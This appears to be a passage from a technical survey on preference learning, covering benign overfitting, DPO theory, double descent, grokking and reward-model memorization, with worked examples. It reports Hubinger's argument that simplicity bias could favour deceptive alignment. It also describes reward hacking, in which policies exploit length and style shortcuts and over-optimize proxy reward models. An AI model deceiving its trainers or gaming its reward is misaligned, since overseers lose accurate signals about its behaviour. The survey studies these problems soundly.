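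The 200 wrong labels in the example were harmless because they had nothing in common. Suppose instead that the labellers always pick the longer response. The better response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200, so the labels are again wrong in exactly 200 cases. Add a length feature $\ell_i$ that is 1 when the better response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The model now fits each label if

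$$w_q + w_\ell\,\ell_i + w_i = y_i, \qquad \text{with } y_i = \ell_i$$

Minimizing the sum of squared weights as before gives length a weight of about 0.998 and quality a weight of about 0.001. The model agrees with 100% of new labels from the same labellers, but it is wrong about every new pair in which the better response is shorter.

The length feature does harm when most of the labels in some recognizable group are wrong, not merely by being present. If the labellers make 200 random errors, 160 among the pairs where the better response is longer and 40 among the others, length gets a weight of 0.0006 and quality keeps its 0.60. The table shows the effect of errors that fall only on the 200 pairs where the better response is shorter, assuming that the labellers make the same kinds of error on new pairs.

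| Wrong labels among the 1,000 | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Agreement with new labels | New pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, spread evenly | 0.599 | 0.001 | 80% | 100% |
| 99, all on pairs where shorter is better | 0.505 | 0.495 | 90% | 100% |
| 101, all on pairs where shorter is better | 0.495 | 0.505 | 90% | 80% |
| 200, all on pairs where shorter is better | 0.001 | 0.998 | 100% | 80% |

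The model in the second row ranks every new pair correctly, but with two more wrong labels, the model in the third row fails on a fifth of them. Agreement with held-out labels is the same in both rows. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, this idealized model would still rank every new pair correctly with 499 of them, because quality would still have a slightly positive weight. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of how likely the model is to fail on new pairs.

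Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers doesn't help, because extra data average out only random errors and these errors aren't random. With ten times as many comparisons, the weight on length rises to 0.9998.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is about predicting labels, so this example doesn't contradict it. The theorem assumes that label noise averages zero for any given features. When labellers always choose by length, the labels contain no noise in this sense, because length predicts them perfectly. The fit is excellent by the theorem's standard, but that standard doesn't account for the difference between what labellers chose and what developers wanted them to choose.

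Real labellers are less consistent, and later measurements show how much reward models learn shortcuts such as length. Errors can also have a pattern without being harmful in this way. If labellers guess when two responses are almost equally good, wrong labels will cluster among these close calls, but labellers will still choose the better response more than half the time there.

### From squared error to DPO's loss

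DPO and reward models use a logistic loss, so margins keep growing even after the model ranks every training comparison correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that a linear model's weights grow roughly in proportion to $\log t$ over $t$ steps of gradient descent. They also proved that the direction of the weights, which alone determines the rankings, approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for weights of a given size.

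The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance to the final direction usually shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. The rankings can therefore keep changing long after the training loss has nearly reached zero.

Growing overconfidence can raise the validation loss even as accuracy improves. If the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises like $\log t$. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

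In the thousand-comparison example, the maximum-margin solution and the minimum-norm fit point in the same direction, for both random errors and length errors. Training long enough with DPO's loss would therefore give the same rankings as training with squared error. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis, 2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, squared error and the multi-class version of the logistic loss both lead to benign overfitting if there are enough suitable features.

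Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the maximum-margin result to DPO. They replace the language model with a linear approximation around its starting point. Each comparison's feature vector is then $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If some change to the parameters can rank all training comparisons correctly, the direction of the DPO update converges to the maximum-margin direction in the space of these feature vectors.

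Only the comparisons with the smallest margin, called support pairs, determine that direction. In the thousand-comparison example, all 1,000 are support pairs, which is why squared error and the logistic loss agree. Real comparisons may be different. For GPT-2 Small and 100 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data, Sasaki and Sato calculated that the linear approximation has at most 14 support pairs. The two losses then give different fits, so the formula with $k^*$ and $R_{k^*}$ doesn't directly apply.

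They also added up each comparison's weight in DPO's gradient, $\sigma(-\hat m)$, over training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the tenth of comparisons with the most weight had 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. Mislabelled comparisons are likely to be in this group, since they are the hardest to fit for a model that has learned a good general rule. In the example with random errors, the 200 wrong labels end up with half of the total weight. But a correct label on an unusual comparison can be just as hard to fit, so a large weight doesn't show that a label is wrong.

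All these results describe the end of very long training, but preference training usually stops after one to three epochs. The linear approximation may also break down during training, as Sasaki and Sato acknowledge. The optimizer matters too. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, fitted all the training labels but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

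Stopping training early prevents the memorization of random errors, but it does not protect against a pattern that most of the labels support. In the example, all weights start at zero, so the first step of gradient descent on the logistic loss counts every comparison equally. With random errors, the 800 correct labels push the quality weight up and the 200 wrong ones push it down, so it moves 600 times as far as any private weight. After this step, the model ranks every new pair correctly and has not fitted any of the wrong labels. If the labellers chose by length, the same step moves the length weight by 1,000 units for every 600 it moves the quality weight, and the model is already wrong about every new pair in which the shorter response is better.

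Neural networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu found that, when each training step used the whole dataset, theirs initially fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. They saw the same in a small network trained on handwritten digits. So even a briefly trained model may have fitted some wrong labels.

### What has been proved about DPO

There appears to be no theorem showing benign overfitting for DPO, for reward models, or for the Bradley–Terry loss that both use. Existing theory covers related questions. For example, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a neural reward model can predict preference probabilities accurately if the true reward function is smooth enough. That result doesn't cover a model that fits every wrong label.

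The closest results for DPO concern training that stops after a limited number of steps. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) analyses a model that reads a statement and answers with a single token. In the main example, the model is asked whether it would say something like "I prefer to play it safe", and "Yes" is the preferred answer if the developers want a risk-averse model. The theory covers $K$ concepts like risk aversion. For each concept, the model's internal representations form two clusters, one for statements that fit the concept and one for statements that don't. All labels are correct, and training changes only the last layer.

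Under these assumptions, the model is very likely to rank all its training comparisons correctly after a specified amount of training. The margins at that point lie between about 0.03 and 1.1, so the loss is still far from zero. If $Q$ is the number of training examples in each cluster, the simplified bound on the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly is

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

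This bound is far too loose for real datasets. Even with a single concept, it falls below 100% only when each cluster has more than about 5.6 billion examples. The theorem also requires tight clusters and representations with at most $5Q$ dimensions. Im and Li ran their experiments on Anthropic's persona dataset, whose 500 statements per cluster would allow 2,500 dimensions, but the model they tested, Llama-2-7B, has 4,096. Limiting the number of dimensions is also roughly the opposite of what benign overfitting needs.

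The experiments support the theory more generally. In Llama-2-7B, representations of different personas shared a large component and were nearly orthogonal once it was removed, as the theory assumes. The theory also predicts that margins grow more slowly when a model learns more concepts at once. Im and Li trained all the model's parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas and found this pattern on both training and test comparisons.

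Wrong labels enter in a later paper. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, consider two kinds. In one, each label flips independently with probability $\epsilon$. In the other, labellers are less reliable when two responses are close in quality. The model again gives one-token answers and has two clusters of representations, this time on a sphere. A parameter $\gamma$ describes how tightly the clusters concentrate, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of comparisons. If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops early enough, then with high probability

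$$\text{error} \le c\, e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and the error is measured against correct labels. With enough comparisons, the model can thus tolerate any rate of random flips below one half. How useful the bound is depends heavily on the data. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about $10^{-15}$ at $\gamma = 1$, but 0.47 at $\gamma = 1/8$, where it guarantees almost nothing.

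To test this, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on persona data with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. They avoided Anthropic's dialogue dataset because other researchers estimate that at least a quarter of its labels are already noisy. One persona was willing to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate, and its two clusters were far apart. The other wanted to remove safety precautions, and its clusters were much closer together. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the first persona than for the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less noise.

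These findings show that DPO can learn a clear distinction despite many random errors. They don't establish benign overfitting, because the theorem covers an early stage of training, when the model may not yet have fitted the wrong labels. The experiments measure only whether the model picks the right one-token answer. The theory gives no comparable guarantee for longer responses, where each token affects the probabilities of the ones after it.

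Im and Li expect their theorem to hold even if every comparison has its own probability of being mislabelled, with $\epsilon$ set to the average. This can't be true in general if the probability depends on what the responses contain. If labellers always choose the longer response, the probability is 1 when the better response is shorter and 0 otherwise. In the thousand-comparison example, the average is 20%, the same as for random flips, but the model learns to prefer longer responses.

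## Double descent and the effect of more epochs

In some experiments, as a model trains on noisy labels, its test error falls, rises as the model comes close to fitting every label, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. It suggests that more training could help a preference model that has begun to overfit.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained a simple model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of random features it could use. With few features, test error followed the U-shaped curve from statistics textbooks. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per image, where the model could not classify new digits. This peak was at the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model can first fit every training label. With many more features,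 test error fell below the lowest point of the U.

### Why error peaks at the threshold

Suppose a model scores comparisons using two features, A and B. The first comparison has A = 1 and B = 0, and its label is 1. The second has A = 1 and B = 0.1, and its label is −1, which is wrong. Only one pair of weights fits both labels exactly, 1 for A and −20 for B. The weight on B must be large because B barely differs between the two comparisons. A new comparison with A = 1 and B = 1 then gets a score of −19, although A alone would have ranked it correctly.

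If we add a feature C that is 1 in the second comparison and 0 elsewhere, many sets of weights fit the labels. The smallest has about −0.20 for B and −1.98 for C. With these weights, the same new comparison scores 0.80. The model still fits the wrong label but no longer needs extreme weights to do so.

Belkin and colleagues explain their curve in the same way. The size of the weights also peaked at the threshold, then shrank as they added more features. In a smaller demonstration, they fitted two curves through the same ten points. The curve built from 4,000 features was much smoother than the jagged one built from 40, and a scaled measure of its weights was 159 rather than 695.

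For a network with one hidden layer, 4,000 training images and ten classes, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the second descent partly because they usually regularize their models, for example by penalizing large weights, which can flatten or hide the peak.

### Model size, data size and training time

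How much a model can fit depends on its training as well as its number of parameters. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples on which it gets close to zero training error:

$$\text{EMC}_\epsilon(T) = \max\{\, n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \epsilon \,\}$$

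"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit, on average, with a training error of at most $\epsilon$, which is set to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. The paper hypothesizes that increasing this complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may increase test error when the two numbers are close. A developer can pass through the range where test error may rise by enlarging the model, changing the amount of data or training for longer.

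To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at many widths for up to 4,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error levelled off near the threshold rather than peaking when the labels were unaltered. It peaked when the researchers made some labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it peaked even without added label errors.

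More data can also hurt, because it gives the model more to fit. In German-to-English translation, some models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. The thousand-comparison example from the previous section behaves similarly if the model has 2,000 weak features and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. The model ranks about 10% of new pairs wrongly with 500 comparisons, 23% with 1,000 and close to 50% with 2,000. With 10,000, the error falls to about 7%, because the model can no longer fit every label and has to average over them.

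In epoch-wise double descent, the model and data stay fixed while training continues. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit all the labels, had a U-shaped test error curve and did best with early stopping. The smallest networks never reached the threshold, and their test error kept falling. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final test error was lower than the first minimum.

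Nakkiran and colleagues saw epoch-wise double descent only in runs with added label noise. Their translation runs, which used unaltered labels, didn't show it. But they think noise matters mainly because it makes the labels hard for the model to represent, so a consistent rule that was effectively random for the network would have the same effect. Some disagreements in preference data could come from such a rule, if a labeller has a stable taste that the model can't easily capture.

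Language models can show epoch-wise double descent under extreme repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens had a higher loss at 200 epochs, but the loss fell with further training. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports a U-shaped validation loss on repeated web text, with the minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and earlier for larger models. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models reduced the later rise, much as Nakkiran and colleagues had found near the threshold.

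### Grokking

In grokking, a model also improves after it has fitted its training data, but it has no earlier period of good validation performance. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) gives the example of a transformer learning division modulo 97. It reached 99% training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% after about 79,000.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking can happen in linear regression with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If some of the initial weights affect predictions on new examples but not on the training examples, fitting the training data doesn't change them, so only weight decay can remove them. With the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.01, halving these weights takes about 6,900 steps, however quickly the model fits its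 training labels. Xu and colleagues show that tuning the training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. Weight decay isn't the only possible cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyses grokking without weight decay, and finds that the delay depends on the initial weights, the strength of the signal and the ratio of examples to dimensions.

The sudden jump in accuracy can hide gradual progress. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separately tracked a network's internal representations and its readout, the last layer, which turns those representations into answers. In several algorithmic tasks, the representations improved throughout training, but the readout at first adapted mainly to the training examples.

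Some reported cases of this delay may also come from unusual settings. Chou and colleagues re-examined one that involved handwritten digits. The earlier researchers had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of 60,000 images. Their final accuracy was about 80%, although a much older method easily reaches 98% on the task. The delay disappeared with ordinary settings.

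Preference training starts with a pre-trained language model, which already has useful representations and usually ranks new comparisons better than chance within the first epoch. A later fall in validation accuracy is therefore different from the long period at chance level that precedes grokking.

### What happens inside the network

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned only the correctly labelled images for about 100 epochs. It then began fitting the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The loss then fell again, even though the network still fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fitted their labels about as closely, but neither had a second descent, so a perfect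 fit is not enough to produce one.

Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same object, such as frogs. The two averages grew apart during training, especially in the later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activations similar to those for the correctly labelled images. They infer that one part of the network learned the general pattern while the rest stored the exceptions. But the medium-sized network separated the two groups about as well and still didn't recover, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

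They also noticed that one neuron in the second hidden layer became far more active than the others at about the time the test loss began to fall. Its activity varied with the object in the image rather than with the assigned label. They suggest that it helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, leaving room for the wrong labels. The evidence for this is only that the two changes happened at about the same time, and the smaller networks eventually developed such neurons too.

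Chou and colleagues interpret the second descent less favourably. In their example, the representations deteriorated while test accuracy fell, and during the recovery the wrong labels increasingly drove the updates to the readout. When they fitted a new readout to the same representations, it did better on correct labels than the network's own readout. Without label noise, both the double descent and these symptoms disappeared.

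In both studies, much of the damage was close to the output. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) varied model size in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. In very large networks, they found that the hidden representations were nearly the same with and without moderate label noise, but the values just before the final output still depended strongly on the noise.

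*Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that the examples a network gets right during the second rise in accuracy are often different from those it lost during the dip, so recovery doesn't simply restore the early network. Most of the training examples it learns then have correct labels, which suggests that it is picking up general patterns that were hard to learn. A preference model that returned to its earlier accuracy could likewise be wrong about different prompts than before, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

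Class imbalance may also cause differences in learning speed, as wrong labels do. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), a classifier of collider events showed epoch-wise double descent on a dataset where some classes were much more common than others, but not on a balanced one. The unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

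### Would longer preference training bring a recovery?

A substantial share of preference labels are noisy, which favours double descent. However, a non-exhaustive search of the literature found no measured second descent in reward-model or DPO training.

The available results mostly show a decline or a plateau with more epochs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter reward model did better with one epoch than with the longer schedules tested. The reward models in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) had their best validation loss and accuracy after the first epoch of a three-epoch run, and *Command A* (2025) reports a collapse in the second epoch. For DPO, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports validation accuracies that, averaged over four combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, were 79.3% after one epoch, 80.0% after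 two and 79.5% after three. These differences are too small to show a decline or a recovery. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two 14-billion-parameter models trained with DPO stopped improving in the fourth and fifth epochs.

These runs are far shorter than the image experiments, so they can't rule out a second descent much later in training. By epoch 7,000, Kubo and colleagues' network had processed 350 million images, counting repeats. Zephyr processed about 192,000 comparisons in its three epochs, and its peak learning rate was 20 times lower.

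The number of epochs can be misleading, however, because a large pre-trained model needs far fewer steps to fit its data. Zephyr already ranked every training comparison correctly after one epoch, so by Nakkiran and colleagues' definition it may have passed the threshold by then. Its better chat scores after three epochs are equally consistent with a second descent and with ordinary improvement. To tell these apart, the developers would have needed to measure ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons throughout training. A fall followed by a rise would have suggested a second descent.

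The validation loss might not fall even if ranking accuracy recovers, because wrong labels in the held-out set add more to the loss as the margins grow. Image researchers often avoid this problem by testing on correct labels, which preference researchers rarely have.

Rising scores on a different measure also do not prove a second descent. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Olmo models trained to imitate the same worked solutions over many epochs. Models trained for 16 epochs memorized the solutions almost perfectly. Their results on held-out imitation data showed overfitting, yet their accuracy on reasoning problems kept rising. Accuracy never dipped, so the rise was not a recovery from an earlier decline.

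Results on small image datasets suggest that double descent depends more on the type of network than on whether it was pre-trained. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, on 5,000 images with 20% of the labels wrong. Increasing the size of these matrices in a pre-trained vision transformer never brought the test loss back below its earlier low, whereas widening a ResNet trained from scratch on the same images did. A transformer trained from scratch also recovered poorly, with a test loss of 4.2 at the smallest width, a peak of 7.4, and 6.8 at the largest width. The experiments varied model size rather than epochs, so they are only indirect evidence about longer preference runs.

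Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that double descent or grokking matters much in practice. They point out that early stopping and other regularization usually remove double descent, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed. They still consider both phenomena useful for testing general theories of learning. The language models trained for 200 epochs show that epoch-wise double descent isn't confined to images, but few developers would repeat their data so often.

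There is therefore little reason to keep training a failing preference run in the hope that it will recover. A second descent also wouldn't correct errors that follow a pattern, such as labellers' preference for longer responses, because even a model far past the threshold learns them.

### The choice among perfect fits

A model has very few ways to fit the data perfectly at the threshold and many beyond it. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger attributes the second descent to training's inductive bias, its tendency to end at some of these fits rather than others. He thinks this bias is roughly a preference for simplicity.

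In a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger disputes the idea that this bias will stop mattering as models and datasets grow. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where enough data outweigh almost any prior belief. But if two models fit the training data perfectly, the data give no reason to prefer either one. Hubinger argues that when the larger model generalizes better, it must be simpler by some measure other than its number of parameters.

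Hubinger considers this important for alignment because a simple model is not necessarily safe. It might be a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, since a general search procedure can be a compact way to handle many situations. The goal might be a proxy that is easier to represent than the intended one. He also suggests that a bias towards simplicity might favour deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later.

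The commenter samsamoa replied that the sharp peak appears only when people train far longer than necessary. With early stopping, larger models improve smoothly, so there may be no point where inductive bias suddenly takes over. Hubinger agreed about early stopping but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones. The claim that larger models are simpler seemed so implausible to him that he thought something about double descent remained unexplained. He also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data, so behaviour beyond the threshold would be irrelevant to them. He thought the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't depend on double descent.

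John Maxwell objected to the word "simple", which can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. The argument about mesa-optimizers assumes that training favours functions with short descriptions, but it may favour smooth ones instead. Belkin and colleagues measured the size of the weights and the smoothness of the fit, which supports his objection. Their evidence doesn't show that training favours compact search procedures.

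Hubinger also suggested that a Bayesian learner might show double descent, first finding hypotheses that fit better and then, past the threshold, ones with higher prior probability. According to Chicago Booth's description of later work by Polson and Sokolov, whether the second descent appears at all depends on the prior, meaning the assumptions made about reasonable parameter values before seeing the data.

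Shah's point about too few parameters is weaker for preference training than for pre-training, since Zephyr fit all its comparisons. Hubinger's central claim also holds in preference training without double descent. Suppose that all 1,000 labels in the running example are correct and that the better response is always longer. Quality and length then predict the labels equally well. If the length feature is half as large as the quality feature, the minimum-norm fit ranks a new pair correctly even when the better response is shorter, but if it is twice as large, the fit ranks that pair wrongly. The training labels are the same in both cases, and both fits have perfect training accuracy. In a language model, pre-training largely determines how strongly the network represents each feature, so it can influence which rule the model learns from the comparisons.

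## What reward models memorize

Many rules fit the same comparisons, and a reward model that trains for long enough also memorizes the comparisons that its rule gets wrong. Developers usually try to prevent this by training for a single epoch. InstructGPT's reward model overfit even within one epoch when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons that shared a response.

Cohere's developers had a similar problem. *Command A* reports that memorization caused a "catastrophic collapse" in their reward models' performance on a second epoch, but gives no figures. The developers therefore trained in two stages on different data. The first stage was one epoch on about four million lower-quality comparisons that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality comparisons and a peak learning rate 13 times lower.

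Cohere also used soft labels, which give the probability $q$ that the chosen response is better instead of just a winner. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(q/(1-q))$, which is 6.9 for the most reliable comparisons, where Cohere set $q$ to 0.999, and 0 for ties. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Other researchers found repeated passes less harmful. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, ranking accuracy fell between the first and third epochs from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on another. Singhal and colleagues usually stopped after one or two epochs, when accuracy no longer improved. They ran five epochs for one analysis and saw no significant loss of accuracy, but they never used those models for reinforcement learning. Validation loss can also rise while accuracy holds steady.

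Extra passes over the same data may be useless. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for either one epoch or four. The validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, hardly better than guessing (0.693), and the four-epoch models were no better at choosing responses. One epoch on 8,000 distinct comparisons, which takes as many steps as four epochs on 2,000, reduced the loss to 0.655.

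### Rare responses and extreme scores

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace the harm from longer training to responses that appear in very few comparisons. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A with a true score of 1 and B and C with true scores of 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that single label has a 27% chance of favouring C.

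If C wins its only comparison, the loss on that comparison falls as C's score rises, and no other comparison limits the score. At convergence, C's score is infinitely far above A's, and a language model trained on these scores would always produce C. The scores of A and B stay close to the truth because the 1,000 labels comparing them include wins for both.

A single step of gradient descent gives a very different result. If all scores start equal, each one moves in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. A beats B about 731 times, loses to B 269 times, and loses to C once, for a net count of 461. C, the rare response, has a net count of 1, so its score hardly moves and A ends up far ahead.

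Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why stopping early works. But counting wins is a crude rule, because a response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has a net count of 200 and outranks one that wins nine of ten, which has a net count of 8. A real epoch also consists of many steps, and most responses in real datasets appear in only a few comparisons. In a language model, the equivalent of C is a feature that rarely occurs. The private features in the thousand-comparison example were like this, and their weights barely moved in the first step.

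### Counterfactual memorization

To tell memorized labels from those that a general rule covers, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* uses a measure called counterfactual memorization. The researchers trained many reward models on different parts of the same dataset and calculated, for each comparison,

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-)\big]}_{\text{models trained on it}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-)\big]}_{\text{models not trained on it}}$$

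If models trained on a comparison give its label an average probability of 0.9 and models not trained on it give 0.4, the comparison's counterfactual memorization (CM) is 0.5, which suggests memorization. If both groups average 0.9, a general rule predicts the label even without training on that comparison.

The researchers drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so the average for models trained without it rests on only five models. The researchers also kept all of a user's comparisons together. CM therefore measures what the models gained from that user's data as a whole, which could include the user's tastes as well as individual labels.

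One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated up to four responses from 1 to 100. The responses came from 21 language models. The other dataset, Community, has 137,000 English comparisons from 770 users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses by a single model.

The reward models started from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained for three epochs, deliberately past the point where validation results were best. A three-billion-parameter model, used in fewer runs, memorized slightly more but led to the same conclusions. Both averages were high for most comparisons, and strongly memorized comparisons were rare.

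To find out what the memorized comparisons had in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They combined these with information about the users and about which model wrote each response, and used a small neural network to predict CM. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and about a third in Community. These are associations, so they don't prove what caused the memorization.

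The reward models memorized easy comparisons more than hard ones. In PRISM, the wider the gap between a user's two ratings, the more confident the models became after training on the comparison. Models that hadn't trained on it did little better on wide gaps than on narrow ones. The researchers consider this backwards, because models should be able to judge clear cases by a general rule and need to memorize only the difficult ones.

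This finding is weaker than it looks. For PRISM, the training loss included the rating gap. For Community, the researchers estimated the gap from how much different users agreed about the same prompt. Where users disagreed, the data contain opposite labels for the same two responses, and no reward model can fit both. Comparisons that people agreed on would therefore look better memorized under almost any training method.

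The reward models also learned how the datasets had been built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models consistently scored some of the 21 language models higher, apparently recognizing their style. When a user picked a response from a low-scoring model, the reward models ranked it much worse if they hadn't trained on it. In Community, they did poorly on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics, but the developers of the Community dataset had recruited nearly all of them in a separate second wave.

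The strongest evidence of a harmful rule concerns length and compliance. On unseen comparisons, the reward models favoured longer, more complex responses and ones that did what the user asked. They ranked short answers and refusals correctly mainly after training on them. In PRISM, the most memorized comparisons were often ones where the user had picked a very brief answer, sometimes a single word.

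Singhal and colleagues had found the same pattern for length by tracking margins over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero. When a reward model was confidently wrong, the labeller had nearly always picked the shorter response.

Storing an exception does little harm by itself, because a record of one user's one-word answer rarely affects other prompts. Memorizing easy comparisons probably wastes capacity and inflates confidence, and the researchers suspect it also makes reward models less robust. Rules that apply to every new response are more dangerous, and memorized exceptions help hide them because the exceptions count as correct in the training accuracy.

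The shortcut based on writing style can raise accuracy on held-out comparisons, because users preferred some of the 21 models to others. In reinforcement learning, a language model could exploit this shortcut by copying the favoured style without giving better answers. The preference for compliance matters most for safety, because a reward model that has learned refusals mainly case by case may score a proper refusal of a new dangerous request below a helpful reply. The researchers didn't test dangerous requests separately, so this is an inference from their results.

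### From wrong scores to worse responses

Reinforcement learning can turn a weak bias into a strong one. In WebGPT, a dataset of answers to general questions, labellers picked the longer response only a little more often than the shorter one. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model for this data, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer responses. In a dataset of dialogues, 27% of the increase remained, and in one of technical questions, 53% did.

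To measure how true quality changes during such training, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90% of them. The paper then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to score the language model's responses.

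The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The formula fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. The whole gain is gone once $d$ is $e$ times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak.

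With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 55, with a gain of 0.74, and returns to its starting value at about 400. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.08 in this example moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 245 and raises the gain to 1.25.

The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Here the gain followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same effect, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods optimize.

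Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like early stopping. It limited how far the language model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

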